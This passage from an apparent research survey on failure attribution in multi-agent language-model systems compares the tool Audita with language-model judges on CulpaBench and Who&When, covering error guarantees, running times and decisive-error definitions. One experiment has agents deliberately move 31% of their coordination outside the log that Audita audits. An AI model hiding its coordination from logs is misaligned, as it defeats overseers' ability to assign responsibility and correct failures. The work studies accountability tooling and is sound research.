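| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version that was not given the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better still, at 0.159. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed nobody, while the language-model judges always named someone, even though the prompt allowed the answer "none".

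These results favour Audita partly because the "true" scores come from the same definition of responsibility and the same kind of duties that Audita uses. A perfect result on CulpaBench shows that the program computes the definition correctly, but not that the definition is right. Without duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics team than changing one step at a time, so its advantage there came from the duties rather than the graded causal test. With the smallest of three language models, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

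The error guarantee concerns false accusations. If the system can repeat a run exactly, with fixed model weights and random seeds, every reported cause has passed an actual re-run. If it can't, Audita repeats both the original and the changed run n times. The probability of reporting a cause that reduces the risk by less than the margin is then at most α. To achieve this, the observed reduction must exceed the margin by

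2 · √(ln(4/α) / (2n)).

For α = 5%, that is about 0.30 with 100 repetitions and 0.09 with 1,000, so Audita can miss weak causes unless it repeats the runs many times. The guarantee also applies to each reported set as a whole. If the causal model adds an irrelevant message to a set that prevents the failure, the re-run still succeeds.

Audita can fully clear an agent only if all influence passes through the log. When the agents deliberately moved 31% of their coordination outside the log, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it still did not over-blame any agent.

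The search tries every combination of interacting candidates, so its running time roughly doubles with each additional candidate. It took 0.92 seconds for 8 candidates, 15 seconds for 12 and 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 20 candidates would take more than an hour. Audita therefore suits short incidents with few relevant messages, or longer ones that the production test can reduce to a few relevant messages.

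### Finding the decisive error in a team of language models

Most researchers who study failures of language-model teams try to attribute each failure to a single agent and a single step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines an agent and a step as a *decisive error* if correcting the agent's action at that step would have turned the failed run into a success. If several pairs qualify, the earliest one is the target. The decisive error may come long before the failure becomes visible. *CoLFA* (2026) adds that wrong content at a step doesn't prove that the error occurred there, since the agent may have received it from another agent.

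Other benchmarks label different errors. According to *DCFA* (2026), TRAIL labels every error in a run, and AgentErrorBench targets mistakes that set off a cascade of others. *DCFA* focuses on the decisive error because it is the most useful point for a repair.

The definition is the but-for test with a tie-breaking rule, so there is no decisive error when two agents each make an error that would ruin the result alone. The tie-break can also single out one agent when correcting either of two would have saved the run. If a researcher agent reports a wrong date and a checker approves it, for example, only the researcher gets the label. Du and Chen found that 95% to 98% of the mathematics team's failures had such a joint cause, usually a solver and the aggregator that should have caught its error.

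The usual test is Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs labelled with the agent and step responsible for each failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the data as 184 runs, each with one decisive step, produced by two agent systems built on GPT-4o. Du and Chen found that 58.7% of the runs had a verifier or orchestrator that stayed silent through the decisive error and wasn't the agent labelled responsible.

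When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Du and Chen's 2026 runs, all with the language model Qwen2.5-72B, gave these accuracies:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Judge goes through the log step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Judge repeatedly halves the log | 41.8% | 33.7% |
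| Audita, reading the log only | 40.8% | 32.1% |

Accuracy in identifying the responsible step has more than doubled since 2025, but accuracy in identifying the responsible agent has not improved. With only 184 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so most of the differences between the methods are too small to rank them. A developer who relied on any of these methods would still look at the wrong step about two times in three, though Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024 and current models may well do better.

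Audita loses its advantage here because Who&When consists of fixed logs. Nobody can re-run the agents to check whether a correction would have prevented the failure, so every method has to guess from the text. A benchmark that supplied the agents along with their logs would allow corrections to be tested directly.

*ASCon* (2026) aims to list every faulty agent rather than a single culprit, along with each agent's faulty steps and types of failure. The list can include both the researcher who reported the wrong date and the checker who approved it. But it doesn't assign degrees of responsibility, so it can't show whether correcting one of them would have been enough.
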